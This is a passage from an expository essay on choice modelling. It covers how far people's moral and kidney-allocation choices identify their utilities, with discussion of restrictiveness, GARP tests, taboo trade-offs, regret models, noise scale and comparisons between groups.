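With a coin toss as the baseline, the weigher's weights are 100% complete for the counter and 77% complete for the ranker. The comparison of the Moral Machine models with a neural network was the same kind of calculation, using the network's error in place of the lowest possible error.

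A model can be complete because it captures something specific about people, or because it could have fitted almost anything. To distinguish these explanations, Fudenberg, Gao and Liang (2020), in *How Flexible is that Functional Form?*, fit the model to random data sets that obey a few basic conditions, such as that people prefer more money to less. For each data set, they divide the error of the best-fitting version of the model by the error of the naive baseline. The average of these ratios is the model's restrictiveness. A value near 0 means the model can fit nearly all the random data sets well, and a value near 1 means it rarely does much better than the baseline.

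One study tested how flexible cumulative prospect theory is, a well-known model of how people value gambles. The version tested has three parameters, one for how the value of money levels off and two for how people distort probabilities. The data were 8,906 reports of the sure sum that people considered as good as a gamble. Predicting the gamble's average payout gave an error of 98.32, prospect theory gave 63.75, and a lookup table of average answers gave 61.87. Prospect theory therefore achieved 95% of the possible improvement over predicting the average payout, a measure called completeness. On random data it still achieved 71%, which makes its restrictiveness only 0.29. Much of the model's success therefore came from its flexibility, even though it has only three parameters.

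| Free parameters | Completeness | Restrictiveness |
|---|---|---|
| Money and both probability parameters | 0.95 | 0.29 |
| Both probability parameters | 0.91 | 0.49 |
| Money parameter only | 0.18 | 0.81 |

Dropping the money parameter lowers completeness by four points and makes the model much more restrictive. Fudenberg and colleagues take this as a sign that probability distortion accounts for most of the model's predictive accuracy. Counting parameters would not have shown how much more restrictive the model becomes, since two of their models of how people play games have the same number of parameters but differ substantially in restrictiveness.

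We can ask the same question about the weighted sum in the kidney example. Consider every rule that reverses its answer when the patients swap places, ties only when all three attributes are tied, and picks a patient whenever some attribute favours that patient and none favours the other. These conditions leave six kinds of conflict, each of which could go either way, so there are 2⁶ = 64 such rules. Positive weights can reproduce only 12 of them exactly, because there are six possible orders of the weights, and in each order the largest weight is either more or less than the sum of the other two. The weighted sum therefore looks restrictive by a measure that the economist Reinhard Selten proposed in 1991, the share of possible data sets that a model explains exactly. But it often comes close to rules that it can't reproduce. For a rule drawn at random from the 64, the best weights match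 on average 91% of the 26 patterns that are not complete ties. An accuracy of 90% on such patterns would therefore be very weak evidence of how somebody decides.

Restrictiveness depends on which made-up data the researcher considers possible, and Fudenberg and colleagues leave that to judgment. Fitted completeness uses only the best parameter values. *Comparing the Empirical Content of Economic Theories* (2026) defines a newer, probabilistic version of completeness that covers the whole range of predictions a theory makes, so a theory that allows many poor predictions gets a lower score.

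A model that scores well on both measures describes a real pattern in the choices, but neither measure can distinguish between two processes that produce the same choices.

### Testing for consistency

Economists can also ask whether any utility function could explain a person's choices, without assuming a particular formula. Suppose you have $12 to divide between yourself and a stranger, and you keep $3 and give $9. Next you have $9, and every dollar you give up becomes $2 for the stranger. You keep $8 and give up $1, so the stranger gets $2. In the first decision, you could have kept $8 and given the stranger $2, with $2 left over. In the second, you could have kept $3 and given the stranger $9, with $1.50 left over. If you prefer more money to less for both of you, no utility function can explain both choices.

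The generalized axiom of revealed preference (GARP) rules out such contradictions, including those that involve longer chains of choices. The economist Sydney Afriat proved in 1967 that choices satisfy GARP exactly when some utility function could have produced them.

In *Giving According to GARP* (2002), James Andreoni and John Miller applied the test to generosity. Participants divided tokens between themselves and another person at exchange rates that varied between decisions. About 98% chose as if they were maximising a utility function, allowing for small slips. More than 40% fitted one of three simple patterns exactly: keeping everything, making the two payoffs equal, or giving the tokens to whoever would get more for them. Someone could follow any of these patterns as a rule, without comparing utilities, and still pass the test.

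How much a pass shows depends on the test's power, which is the chance that someone who isn't maximising anything will fail it. In 1987 Stephen Bronars proposed measuring power by running the test on random choices. If a survey asks about all three pairs of three patients, six of the eight possible sets of answers give a consistent ranking, so most people who answered by tossing a coin would pass and the test has little power. With all 28 pairs of eight patients, as in Freedman and colleagues' survey, only about one coin-tosser in 6,700 would pass. Even this test can't distinguish the weigher from the ranker, since both rank the eight patients consistently.

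In *The Moral Mind(s) of Large Language Models*, Seror (2025) tested the consistency of 39 language models of the 2024 generation. Each model answered the same five moral questions 161 times, including whether it is acceptable to withhold the truth to spare someone's feelings. Each time, it had to choose from a different list of 100 combinations of answers. The lists left out many combinations, so even a consistent model could fail a strict test. Seror therefore compared each model's consistency score with the scores of sets of random choices from the same lists. Seven of the 39 models scored higher than 95% of the random sets, compared with about two expected by chance. Seror warns that the coherence may be "surface-level mimicry of moral discourse", which the test can't rule out.

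### How people describe their kidney decisions

*Can AI Model the Complexities of Human Moral Decision-Making?* reports interviews with 20 members of the American public, who described several different decision rules. The researchers asked each person which attributes should count and went through three pairs of kidney patients with them. Ten of the 20 used thresholds or other non-linear transformations. Some considered only whether a patient had dependents, so two children counted no more than one. Others had heard that patients live five to ten years on dialysis, and gave weight to waiting time only once it reached that range.

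One pair of patients shows how different procedures can produce identical answers in the recorded data. Patient A had more dependents, more years to gain and a healthier weight, while patient B could work more hours and had waited longer. Fourteen of the 20 participants chose A. One gave A three points and B two, and added that dependents and years of life counted for more. Another dismissed work hours and waiting time, which left only reasons for choosing A. A third thought a two-year difference in waiting time was too small to matter and decided by years of life.

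When the attributes conflicted, eight participants described settling at least one choice by a single attribute, and four described using points. They did not all use the same attribute. On one pair, one person decided by years of life and chose B, while another thought the pros and cons cancelled out and decided by time on the waiting list.

Many participants said that assigning weights and adding them up best described what they did, although they could give only relative weights. This gives some support to the weighted sum, but the interviewers had just shown them that description as one of five options. Some participants also confused how they had decided with how they thought a hospital should decide. The researchers considered the reasons people gave while making the choices more informative, but each person gave reasons for only three decisions, and some changed their minds along the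 way.

Cousins, Keswani and colleagues (2025) built such habits into a model in *Towards Cognitively-Faithful Decision-Making Models to Improve AI Alignment*. An editing rule first transforms each attribute, for instance by reducing the number of dependents to "none" or "some". An aggregation rule then combines the edited attributes to make a choice. The model learns the editing rules from one person's answers, and can let the rule for one attribute depend on the value of another. The only limit on the shape of an editing rule is that it must be monotonic, so more of an attribute can't help at one point on the scale and hurt at another.

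Cousins and colleagues used two existing data sets, one with about 383 answers from each of 15 people and the other with about 330 from each of 40. They also simulated five deciders whose rules they knew, with 1,000 choices each. One gives a point for more years to gain, a point for having any dependents and a point for waiting more than six years, then adds random noise. Two go down a list of attributes until one decides the choice. Another adds points after shrinking large differences in years gained, and the last counts favourable attributes. For every decider, real or simulated, they fitted the models to 70% of the answers and predicted the rest.

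| Model | 15 people | 40 people | Simulated deciders |
|---|---|---|---|
| Logistic model (weighted sum) | 0.90 | 0.89 | 0.85 |
| Decision tree | 0.83 | 0.79 | 0.82 |
| Random forest | 0.86 | 0.85 | 0.87 |
| Editing rules plus aggregation | 0.90 | 0.90 | 0.89 |

For real people, the new model's accuracy is at most one percentage point above the weighted sum's. Accuracy alone gives no reason to think that anybody edits anything. The experiment's design helps explain why the two models perform so similarly. In the first data set, every attribute had three levels, such as zero, one or two dependents, so a threshold and a straight line differ only in where they put the middle level.

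The simulated deciders provide better evidence because their rules are known. For the decider that assigns points, the model recovered the jump between zero and one dependent and the extra value of a wait above six years. It described the rule much better than the logistic model did, but was only slightly more accurate (0.76 against 0.74). The tree's accuracy was 0.68.

But the fitted model adds up the edited attributes even if the person deciding does not. It can match the choices of someone who goes down a list only if its scores are steep, like the weights 4, 2 and 1 that reproduced the ranker's choices. The model can therefore show how a person treats each attribute and still misdescribe how that person combines them.

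### Taboo trade-offs and regret

People may also object to the trade-off itself. Psychologists use the term "taboo trade-off" for giving up something sacred, such as a life, for something ordinary, such as money. In *Taboo trade-off aversion in choice behaviors*, Smeele, van Cranenburgh and colleagues (2025) added this aversion to the standard model as a penalty. An option loses a fixed amount of utility if it leads to more deaths but costs less money than the alternative. Paying more to save lives carries no penalty.

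In the first experiment, 708 people in the Netherlands chose between health insurance policies that differed in monthly premiums and in deaths from inadequate coverage. Adding the penalties to the model improved the log-likelihood over 9,912 choices from −6,647 to −6,575. The improvement is statistically significant, but it raises the probability the model gives to a typical answer by less than 1%. The implied value of saving 1,000 lives, however, fell from €1.98 to €0.57 a month, a factor of about 3.5.

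The second figure leaves out the penalty, so neither figure is simply what people would pay. If a policy cut premiums below their current level but caused 1,000 more deaths than the alternative, the standard model's weights imply that people would accept it for a saving of about €2 a month. The taboo model's weights imply that the saving would have to be about €21, because the penalty applies in full however many people die. The two models imply the same saving at a difference of about 14,000 deaths, and beyond that the standard model implies the larger one. A government could reach quite different conclusions from two models that fit almost equally well.

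Smeele and colleagues interpret the penalty as moral discomfort. Several people in their pilot studies expressed discomfort or struggled to compare lives with money, but the choices alone don't establish this interpretation. Each decision in the experiment involved a taboo trade-off, so the penalty works like a bonus for whichever policy causes fewer deaths. People who followed the rule "choose fewer deaths" would produce a similar bonus without feeling any discomfort.

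In their second experiment, on paying to make more organs usable for transplants, they found no significant penalty when they fitted one model to all 691 respondents. They also fitted models that divide respondents into groups with different weights. They set the penalty to zero in any group where it came out significantly positive, as if people liked the taboo option, because a positive value would contradict the theory. This made the group results a weaker test of the theory.

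Another proposal is that people try to minimise regret. In the random regret model, choosing an option causes regret on every attribute where a rejected option is better, and a large shortfall hurts more than an equally large advantage pleases. The regret from choosing A over B is

R(A) = Σ ln(1 + exp(βₘ(xₘ(B) − xₘ(A))))

where the sum runs over the attributes m, βₘ is an attribute's weight and xₘ is its value. With more than two options, the regrets from all the rejected ones add up. People then choose the option with the least regret, subject to the same kind of random noise as in the logit model.

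For any choice between two options, this regret model gives the same probabilities as the logit model. Since ln(1 + eᶻ) − ln(1 + e⁻ᶻ) = z, the difference R(B) − R(A) equals the sum of βₘ(xₘ(A) − xₘ(B)), which is the ordinary difference in utility. Choices between two kidney patients or in two-option Moral Machine dilemmas therefore cannot show whether people maximise utility or minimise this kind of regret, however many choices are collected.

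The utility model and the regret model make different predictions when there are three options. Suppose patient A is 3 units better than B on one attribute and 3 units worse on another, patient C is halfway between them on both, and each attribute has a weight of 1. Both models predict an even split for any choice between two of these patients. If all three need the same kidney, the utility model gives each a one-in-three chance of being chosen, while the regret model gives C a 62% chance.

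*Random regret and moral decision making* (Chorus, 2015) summarised comparisons of utility and regret models on a few dozen data sets, many of them about travel. Utility models fitted best in about a third of the data sets, regret models in another third, and a mixture of the two in the rest. The differences in fit were usually statistically significant but often small. In a study of demand for electric vehicles, the utility and regret models had almost the same overall fit but predicted a different most likely choice in 7% of cases.

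Regret and utility models fit similarly partly because of the regret formula. When weights are small relative to the random term, the regret curve is nearly straight, so the model behaves like a utility model. Chorus and colleagues therefore added a parameter that controls how sharply the curve bends. This version fitted much better in four of the ten data sets they re-examined and reduced to the utility model in another four. So choices can sometimes show which rule fits better, if the survey offers at least three options and the model can capture the difference.

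### When the process does not matter

Someone who only needs forecasts can reasonably say that this doesn't matter. If the weigher's weights predict the ranker's choices, the forecast is just as good even though the ranker never weighs anything. Dawes's results support this view, because simple sums predicted students' grades better than the people whose judgment they replaced. Cousins and colleagues accept it for online recommendations, where accurate prediction may be all that anyone needs.

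A simple utility model can predict new choices well even if people decide by a different rule, provided the new choices involve the same attributes over the same range, in similar combinations, with the same number of options. Its predictions can fail when one of these changes. Suppose a person cares only whether a patient has any dependents, and a researcher fits a weighted sum to choices between patients with zero, one or two. The model will predict a strong preference for a patient with six dependents over a patient with one, although the person has no preference between them. The model's accuracy on the original choices would not reveal this mistake.

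*Using Machine Learning to Generate, Clarify, and Improve Economic Models* (2025) describes economic models as generally less accurate than flexible machine learning but more likely to carry over to new settings. Smeele, Chorus and colleagues (2023), in *Towards machine learning for moral choice analysis in health economics*, reviewed 277 studies and recommended combining the two approaches, using machine learning to help find a better utility formula. A formula that carries over well may still misdescribe how people decide, but predicting choices in unfamiliar cases rules out more alternative decision rules than predicting more choices in familiar ones.

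The reply also depends on there being an outcome to forecast. Dawes could check a model against grades, so it didn't matter whether the model reasoned like a human judge. But no later event shows who should have received a kidney. Cousins and colleagues argue that in such cases people must be able to examine how a model reaches its decisions. One person interviewed about kidney allocation worried that AI systems "don't have my thought process" and might rank the priorities differently. But copying people's thought processes would also copy shortcuts that they might not defend. For example, someone who ignores a two-year difference in waiting time to make a hard choice easier may not want a hospital to do the same.

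## What choices can identify about one person's utilities

Suppose one person, Nora, decides about kidneys as a random utility model with a weighted sum describes. Her weights never change, and a researcher can ask her about every pair in a survey as many times as it takes to learn the exact probability that she chooses A over B in each pair. A quantity is identified if these probabilities and the model's assumptions leave only one possible value for it. Nora's utilities are not identified, however many questions she answers.

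### The zero point

In the logit model, the probability of choosing A depends only on the difference V(A) − V(B), so adding 10 to every patient's utility leaves all the probabilities the same.

In Freedman and colleagues' kidney survey, a 70-year-old heavy drinker with cancer in remission has a utility of 0 only because the coding gives a 0 to the less favoured value of each attribute. The opposite coding would give a healthy young light drinker a utility of 0 and everyone else a negative utility, but the model's predictions would be identical.

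This makes percentages of utility meaningless. The young heavy drinker in that survey had a utility of 3.65 and the old light drinker 3.26, so the first utility is 12% higher. Adding 10 to both would make it 3% higher. Gao (2026), in *When "Normalization Without Loss of Generality" Loses Generality*, compares this to temperature. Warming from 1°C to 11°C is an increase of 1,000% in Celsius, 53% in Fahrenheit and 3.6% in Kelvin.

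Because of the constant, Nora's choices also can't reveal anything she feels equally about both options. Two visitors to the Moral Machine could have the same choice probabilities in every dilemma even if one finds both outcomes tolerable and the other finds both monstrous.

Differences in utility matter here because the model adds noise to utility. *Generalized Multivariate Extreme Value Models for Explicit Route Choice Sets*, a 2018 paper on how travellers choose routes, also describes models that multiply utility by noise, so that only the ratio of the utilities matters. If utility is the number of years a transplant would add, a model with additive noise treats a choice between 1 and 2 years like one between 20 and 21, while a model with multiplicative noise treats it like one between 20 and 40. According to the paper, neither property is likely to be realistic.

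### The unit of measurement

Write s for the size of the noise and d for the contrast between two patients, which is A's list of attributes minus B's. The logit model then becomes

P(A chosen over B) = 1 / (1 + exp(−w·d/s))

Suppose A has one more unit of the first attribute and the patients are otherwise alike. With weights (2, 1) and noise 1, w·d/s is 2/1 = 2, and the probability is 0.88. With weights (4, 2) and noise 2, w·d/s is 4/2 = 2, so the probability is the same. For one unit of the second attribute, both versions give 0.73. They also give the same probability for every other pair, because multiplying the weights and the noise by the same number leaves w/s unchanged.

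A researcher therefore has to choose a unit. If Nora had the weights from the kidney survey, these three conventions would describe her equally well:

| Convention | Age | Drinking | Cancer | Noise | P(young heavy drinker over old light drinker) |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Noise = 1 | 2.42 | 2.03 | 1.23 | 1 | 0.60 |
| Weights sum to 1 | 0.426 | 0.357 | 0.217 | 0.176 | 0.60 |
| Cancer weight = 1 | 1.97 | 1.65 | 1 | 0.81 | 0.60 |

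Most software fixes the scale of the noise. *Moneymetric and heteroscedastic specification*, a worked example from the Swiss technical university EPFL, instead sets the weight on cost to −1. Utility is then measured in Swiss francs, and the researcher has to estimate the scale of the noise.

Only one of these quantities can be set freely. In *The Missing Coefficients*, Shen, Wu and colleagues (2026) infer how much a user cares about different qualities of an AI model's output, using weights that sum to 1. They also rescale each contrast so that its largest entry is 1. If they set the noise to 1 as well, their model could only predict probabilities between 27% and 73%, however firm the user's preferences were.

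A nested logit model groups similar options together, and each group can have its own noise level. *Nested logit* (2026) shows that the researcher still has to fix exactly one of these levels. Choices determine the others relative to it, except in groups with only one option.

The size of the noise also depends on which factors the researcher records, because scale reflects the influence of everything outside the model relative to the factors in it (Hess and Train 2017). Suppose the survey shows Nora a randomly assigned photograph of each patient, and her reactions to the faces make up half the variance of the noise. If the researcher starts recording those reactions and still sets the size of the noise to 1, all the other weights rise by about 41%, because the remaining noise is smaller by a factor of √2, even though Nora cares about age exactly as much as before. The same ambiguity arises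 when researchers compare one person's weights with another's.

### What inconsistent answers add

Many economists have held that choices reveal only the order of a person's preferences, a view that Baccelli and Mongin (2016) call ordinalism in *Choice-based cardinal utility*. They contrast it with the work of the philosopher Patrick Suppes, who looked for ways to measure differences in utility from choices. Suppose someone prefers hot chocolate to coffee more strongly than they prefer tea to herbal tea. One choice from each pair can't show which preference is stronger. But if the person picks hot chocolate over coffee 90% of the time and tea over herbal tea 60% of the time, a random utility model with the same noise in both pairs implies a larger difference in utility between hot chocolate and coffee.

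That gap may or may not also be a difference in how much the person cares. Suppes interpreted choices between uncertain prospects as evidence of differences in preference, but Baccelli and Mongin find it less clear what he thought about choice probabilities.

Without noise, the gaps between utilities can't be measured, because the person always picks the option with the higher utility. With very large noise, every choice is close to a coin toss. *Error Bounds for Statistical Estimators in BTL Model* (2026) describes both extremes.

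If Nora chose without noise, she would give the same answers to all 28 kidney pairs with weights of 2.42, 2.03 and 1.23 as with weights of 100, 99 and 2. In the first set, cancer counts about half as much as age, and in the second it counts a fiftieth as much. Maximum likelihood can't show which set is right. It doesn't even give a finite estimate, because scaling up either set always makes her perfectly consistent answers more probable. A survey with finely graded attributes would narrow the range of weights that fit her answers, since the researcher could look for the point at which she switches from one patient to the other.

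### From probabilities to utility gaps

To turn a probability into a utility gap, a researcher has to assume a distribution for the noise. In the logit model, a probability p implies a gap of ln(p/(1 − p)). If the noise is normal, which gives the probit model, the gap is the point below which a share p of the normal curve lies:

| Probability of choosing A | Gap with logit | Gap with normal noise |
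|---|---|---|
| 0.60 | 0.41 | 0.25 |
| 0.75 | 1.10 | 0.67 |
| 0.90 | 2.20 | 1.28 |
| 0.99 | 4.60 | 2.33 |
| 0.999 | 6.91 | 3.09 |

The logit gaps are larger partly because the two models measure utility in different units, but rescaling can't make the columns agree. Suppose one extra unit of one attribute leads Nora to choose A 99% of the time, and one extra unit of another leads her to choose it 75% of the time. The first weight is then 4.2 times the second with logit, but 3.4 times with normal noise.

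Gao therefore treats the choice between logit and probit as a substantive assumption about the person. Setting the size of the noise within either model is only a convention. *Bayesian Paired-Comparison with the bpcs Package* (2021) notes that the two models usually give similar estimates, which is partly because the columns are almost proportional up to a probability of about 0.9. The choice of model matters more in lopsided dilemmas, such as a baby against a cat, where an occasional mistaken choice can also change the implied utility gap a lot.

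Unlimited data allows a partial test of the assumption. If Nora chooses X over Y 88% of the time and Y over Z 88% of the time, logit predicts she'll choose X over Z 98.2% of the time, and probit predicts 99.1%. Telling these predictions apart would take roughly a thousand answers about X and Z alone.

*Generalized Thurstone Models for Ranking* (Yellott, 1980) reviews proofs that choices between two options depend only on the difference between two random terms. Some noise distributions shaped quite differently from the Gumbel produce exactly the same pairwise probabilities. Choices among three or more options can distinguish many of these distributions, but choice experiments cannot identify the true mean and variance of the noise.

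Suppose Nora chooses X over Y 88% of the time, Y over Z 75% of the time and X over Z 96% of the time. A logit model puts the utility gap between X and Y at about 2.0 and the gap between Y and Z at about 1.1. If the researcher assumes only that a larger gap means a higher probability, gaps of 10 and 0.1 fit just as well, because some rising curve passes through all three probabilities. Under that assumption, Nora's answers show only that the gap between X and Y is the larger of the two.

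Kallus (2025), in *Semiparametric Preference Optimization*, studies this problem for language models trained on human comparisons, where assuming the wrong curve can bias the inferred utilities. Richer sets of options help because gaps must add up: the gap from X to Z is the gap from X to Y plus the gap from Y to Z. Let m be a function that turns the true gaps into a rival set of gaps. The rival gaps must add up too, so

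m(u + v) = m(u) + m(v)

If the options are varied enough for the equation to hold across the whole range of gaps, its only increasing solutions are straight lines through zero, so the rival gaps are just the true gaps measured in a different unit. With three patients, the equation applies to very few values of u and v, so many rivals like 10 and 0.1 remain possible.

### Attributes that vary together

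Suppose every 30-year-old in a survey has young children and no 70-year-old does. Whenever Nora chooses between a 30-year-old and a 70-year-old, the younger patient is also the one with children. If her weights are 2 for youth and 0 for children, the younger patient's utility is higher by 2. It is also higher by 2 if the weights are 1 and 1, 0 and 2, or 5 and −3. All four pairs predict that she will choose the younger patient 88% of the time, so we can't determine which pair is right by collecting more answers to the same survey.

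These weights give very different predictions for patients outside the survey. If a childless 30-year-old competes with a 70-year-old who has young children, weights of 2 on age and 0 on children predict an 88% chance that Nora chooses the younger patient. Weights of 1 and 1 predict 50%, and weights of 0 and 2 predict 12%. The weights also describe different values, since Nora cares only about age in the first case and only about children in the last.

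In general, two sets of weights w and w′ give the same probability for a pair exactly when

(w − w′)·d = 0

In the example, every contrast between a young and an old patient is (1, 1) or (−1, −1). The difference between the weights (2, 0) and (0, 2) is (2, −2), so its dot product with either contrast is zero. Shen and colleagues rule this out by requiring the contrasts to span the attribute space, which means that adding and subtracting multiples of the survey's contrasts can produce any possible difference in attributes. Two sets of weights that agree on every contrast must then be the same, apart from the choice of unit.

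The kidney survey easily meets this condition. If we ignore the order of the patients, its 28 pairs contain 13 different contrasts. If we knew the choice probabilities exactly, the three contrasts that change one attribute each would be enough to determine the weights. We can use the other ten to test whether a weighted sum is right.

Adding questions to a survey doesn't necessarily add independent contrasts. In one of Shen and colleagues' tasks, on summarising radiology reports, the 29 weights sum to 1, so 28 can vary freely. Ten comparisons provide direct information about at most ten independent combinations of those weights. The same limit applies to Kim and colleagues' Moral Machine model, which had 18 weights and eight answers per person.

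The condition can also fail because of how the researcher writes the model, as seems to have happened with the duplicated contrast terms in Agrawal and colleagues' final model. Adding more dilemmas cannot separate the weights on such terms.

A similar condition applies when each option has its own score instead of a weighted sum. If Nora compares kidney patients only with kidney patients and liver patients only with liver patients, each group has its own zero point, and her answers can't show whether she would favour the best liver patient over the worst kidney patient. According to *ResponseRank* (2025), the condition for estimating Bradley–Terry scores up to a single constant is that the comparisons form a strongly connected network. This means that a chain leads from any item to any other, with each item in the chain chosen over the next at least once. The same kind of problem arises for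 reward models when people compare each reply only with other replies to the same prompt.

### Ratios of weights

If the assumed error distribution is right and the contrasts span the attribute space, Nora's choices determine the sign of each weight, the ratio of any two weights (as long as the divisor isn't zero), and the probabilities for all pairs within the design. They also determine marginal effects, the changes in probability that follow from small changes in an attribute. Gao shows that none of these depends on the convention used for the unit.

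The ratio of two weights is useful to report because it is a rate of exchange. Suppose Nora's weights are 0.8 for each dependent and 0.2 for each year on the waiting list. The ratio is 4, so one extra dependent makes up for four fewer years of waiting. Two patients who differ only in this way have equal utilities, and she chooses each half the time. Doubling the noise wouldn't change this, and neither would replacing logit with probit. A researcher could test the ratio by lengthening the wait of the patient with fewer dependents until Nora's choices split evenly.

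If one attribute is money, the ratio is a price, such as Smeele and colleagues' figure of €1.98 a month for saving 1,000 lives.

Ratios of weights are harder to interpret for yes-or-no attributes. In the kidney survey, the weight on age was 1.97 times the weight on cancer, but cancer is either present or absent, so we can't vary its amount until it offsets the difference in age. The ratio therefore depends on the logit curve. The model predicts that people choose the younger patient 92% of the time when the patients differ only in age, and the patient without cancer 77% of the time when they differ only in cancer. Converting those probabilities with the normal curve instead gives a ratio of 1.86.

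A single ratio can also mislead when utility isn't linear. Suppose the utility of extra years of life is their square root. Going from 1 year to 4 then adds as much as going from 9 to 16, so three years count as much as seven. A weighted sum applies the same rate to every year, and that rate depends on which patients the survey included. The researcher should instead report the rate at particular points, such as for a patient with 2 years to gain and one with 12.

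Curved utilities also complicate the convention of setting the noise to 1. *Eliciting Von Neumann-Morgenstern utility from discrete choices with response error* (2026), which studies choices between gambles, explains that this is safe when utility is linear. For utilities that level off, the paper estimates the noise together with the curve. That estimate is still not an absolute measure of noise because, as *Error Bounds for Statistical Estimators in BTL Model* points out, when researchers normalise the utility function, the noise has meaning only relative to that normalisation.

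Ratios of weights become unstable when the weight in the denominator is close to zero. Suppose the first weight is 2 and the second is 0.05, so the ratio is 40. If the second weight were −0.05, the ratio would be −40. Yet the chance that Nora chooses an option with one more unit of the second attribute, all else equal, would fall only from 51% to 49%. Gao recommends dividing all the weights by their overall length, the square root of the sum of their squares. The second weight then changes only from 0.025 to −0.025, which better reflects how little her choices change.

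### What "twice as much" can mean

A reader of Nora's results might conclude that she values a life twice as much. If this means that saving a life counts for twice as much to her as preventing a serious injury, it is a claim about the ratio of two weights, and her choices can support it, subject to the cautions about the error distribution and the shape of the utility function.

Nora's choices can't support the claim that she values one patient twice as much as another, because that ratio depends on where the utility scale's zero point is set. Even the same fitted model can suggest different ratios. In the kidney survey, the young heavy drinker's utility is 1.12 times the old light drinker's, but the Bradley–Terry score, exp(V), is 1.48 times as high. The second ratio is the odds of choosing the young heavy drinker over the old light drinker. It doesn't measure how much more Nora values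 that patient, and Freedman and colleagues gave a similar warning about their own scores.

Now suppose Nora's weights can change. A researcher surveys her in January and again in June, sets the noise to 1 both times, and finds that every estimated weight has doubled. She may care twice as much about everything in the survey, or she may have been more distracted in January. Setting the noise to 1 both times assumes that it didn't change, which nobody has measured. If only the weight on lives had doubled, the ratios would show that lives now matter more to her relative to the other attributes.

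Perhaps "cares twice as much, with twice the noise" describes a different state of mind from the unscaled description, or perhaps both describe the same one and there is no difference to discover. Choices between pairs fit both descriptions equally well, so a researcher who wants to tell them apart needs other evidence. For a reward model that estimates an average score and a noise level for each reply, *Variance-aware Reward Modeling with Anchor Guidance* (2026) proposes adding information about how likely each reply, judged by itself, is to exceed two set thresholds. If the noise is normally distributed, as the model assumes, the two thresholds fix the zero point and the unit, much as the freezing and boiling points of water do for Celsius.

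## Strength of values versus noise when people are compared

Ines and Tom answer the same kidney survey, and a researcher fits a separate logit model to each, setting the noise to 1 both times. Ines's weights are 2 for each dependent and 1 for each year on the waiting list, and Tom's are 1 and 0.5. Both treat one dependent as worth two years of waiting, so they favour the same patient in every pair, but Tom chooses that patient less reliably. If patient A has one more dependent than patient B and they are otherwise alike, Ines chooses A 88% of the time and Tom 73%.

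Choice modellers would say that Ines and Tom have the same tastes, because the ratio of their weights is the same, and that they differ in scale. Hess and Train (2017), in *Correlation and Scale in Mixed Logit Models*, define scale heterogeneity as differences between people in how much the factors outside a model affect their choices, relative to the factors inside it. Because the definition is relative, several quite different people could have Tom's weights:

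- Tom cares half as much as Ines about both attributes and answers as carefully as she does. His true weights are 1 and 0.5, and his noise is 1.
- Tom cares as much as Ines but answers carelessly. His true weights are 2 and 1, and his noise is 2.
- Tom cares as much as Ines and is just as careful, but he also responds to something the survey leaves out, such as the life he imagines each patient leading. If these imagined lives have nothing to do with the listed attributes, the model treats his reactions to them as noise. Variances add, so reactions with 1.7 times the spread of his other noise double the total.

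The first two cases give the same probabilities for every pair of patients, because doubling both the weights and the noise cancels out. The third case matches them exactly if Tom's reactions follow a particular bell-shaped distribution, and approximately if they follow a similar one. More answers from Tom would not help tell the cases apart. But a hospital consulting him would want to know which case applied, since he might have weak views, strong views that he expressed badly, or a moral concern that the survey missed.

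### Comparing groups

Sociologists had the same problem when they compared men with women. Allison (1999), in *Comparing Logit and Probit Coefficients Across Groups*, used the careers of 301 male and 177 female biochemists to predict whether an assistant professor would be promoted in a given year. In separate logit models, each published article raised the odds of promotion by about 8% for men and 3.5% for women, which makes it look as if departments gave women less credit for the same work.

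But every weight in the women's model was only 25% to 86% as large as the corresponding weight in the men's. Allison points out that women's careers varied more in that period, so unmeasured factors may have mattered more to their promotions. That alone would shrink all the weights in the women's model. In larger models of the same careers, which included more of these factors, the men's weights were not systematically larger.

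Leaving out a factor shrinks logit weights even if the factor is unrelated to everything in the model. Suppose two groups both give a weight of 1 to being the younger patient. In each pair, one patient also has occupation A and the other has occupation B, assigned at random, but the researcher leaves occupation out of the model. The first group ignores occupation. The second gives occupation A a weight of 2, so the younger patient's advantage is 3 in half the pairs and −1 in the other half. They choose the younger patient 95% of the time in the first kind of pair and 27% in the second, which averages 61%. A logit model with age alone therefore gives the second group a weight of 0.45 on age, less than half the first group's weight, although the two groups care equally about age.

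In ordinary linear regression, leaving out a variable unrelated to the others does not bias their estimates. In a probit model, if the omitted influence is normally distributed and σ times as large as the remaining noise, every weight is multiplied by 1/√(1 + σ²), which makes it smaller. Allison notes that a very similar result holds for logit.

In marketing, Swait and Louviere (1993) had already warned in *The Role of the Scale Parameter in the Estimation and Comparison* that the unit of utility in a logit model depends on the size of the noise. In their test for comparing two groups, the researcher first fits each group separately, then fits a joint model in which the groups share the same weights, except that a single number λ multiplies all of the second group's. With K attributes, the separate fits have 2K free parameters and the joint model has K + 1. If the separate fits are better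 by more than chance would explain, the groups' weights are not proportional, so their tastes differ. Otherwise, the researcher tests whether λ differs from 1.

If two groups had the weights of Ines and Tom, the test would find no difference in taste and would estimate λ at 0.5. Researchers usually call this a difference in noise or consistency, but that assumes both groups hold their values equally strongly, and the test provides no evidence for that.

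Allison tested the biochemists in much the same way. When he assumed that all the true effects were equal for men and women and let the noise differ, he estimated that the men's noise was 26% smaller. Letting the effects differ as well did not significantly improve the fit (p = 0.13), but with so few women in the data, this is weak evidence that the effects were equal. When he let only the effect of articles differ, along with the noise, his estimates of that effect were still 0.072 for men and 0.041 for women, though the difference was not significant.

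He also describes a limitation that more data would not remove. If departments gave 40% less weight to everything on a woman's record, every true effect would be 40% smaller for women, but someone using the test would attribute the whole gap to noise and find no difference in how departments treated women.

Comparing a single attribute requires a further assumption. Tutz (2019), in *Modelling Heterogeneity*, shows that researchers can estimate the relative noise of two groups if they assume that at least one attribute has the same true weight in both. Suppose the fitted weights are (2, 1) in one group and (1, 1) in the other:

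| Attribute assumed to matter equally | Second group's noise | Second group's true weights | Conclusion about the second group |
|---|---|---|---|
| First | 2 | (2, 2) | Cares twice as much about the second attribute |
| Second | 1 | (1, 1) | Cares half as much about the first attribute |

Both rows predict the same choices. Picking the attribute whose fitted weights look most alike means assuming that the noise is equal. Allison acknowledges that the fitted weights offer no foolproof way to make this choice.

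Tutz discusses a 2017 paper by Jouni Kuha and Colin Mills, who call this problem "largely chimerical" because researchers often want to know only about the observed outcome. For example, researchers can use the model for women to estimate how much an extra article changes a woman's chance of promotion, without knowing the size of the noise. This is a good defence of the predictive claim. But the problem remains for a researcher who wants to know whether two countries value young lives equally, because that depends on the true weights.

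### Letting every person have different weights

Instead of sorting people into groups, a researcher can assume that everybody has their own weights and estimate how those weights are distributed. This is a mixed logit model. If f(β) is the distribution of the weights β across the population, the probability of one person's series of answers is

P(answers) = ∫ P(answer 1 | β) × P(answer 2 | β) × … × f(β) dβ

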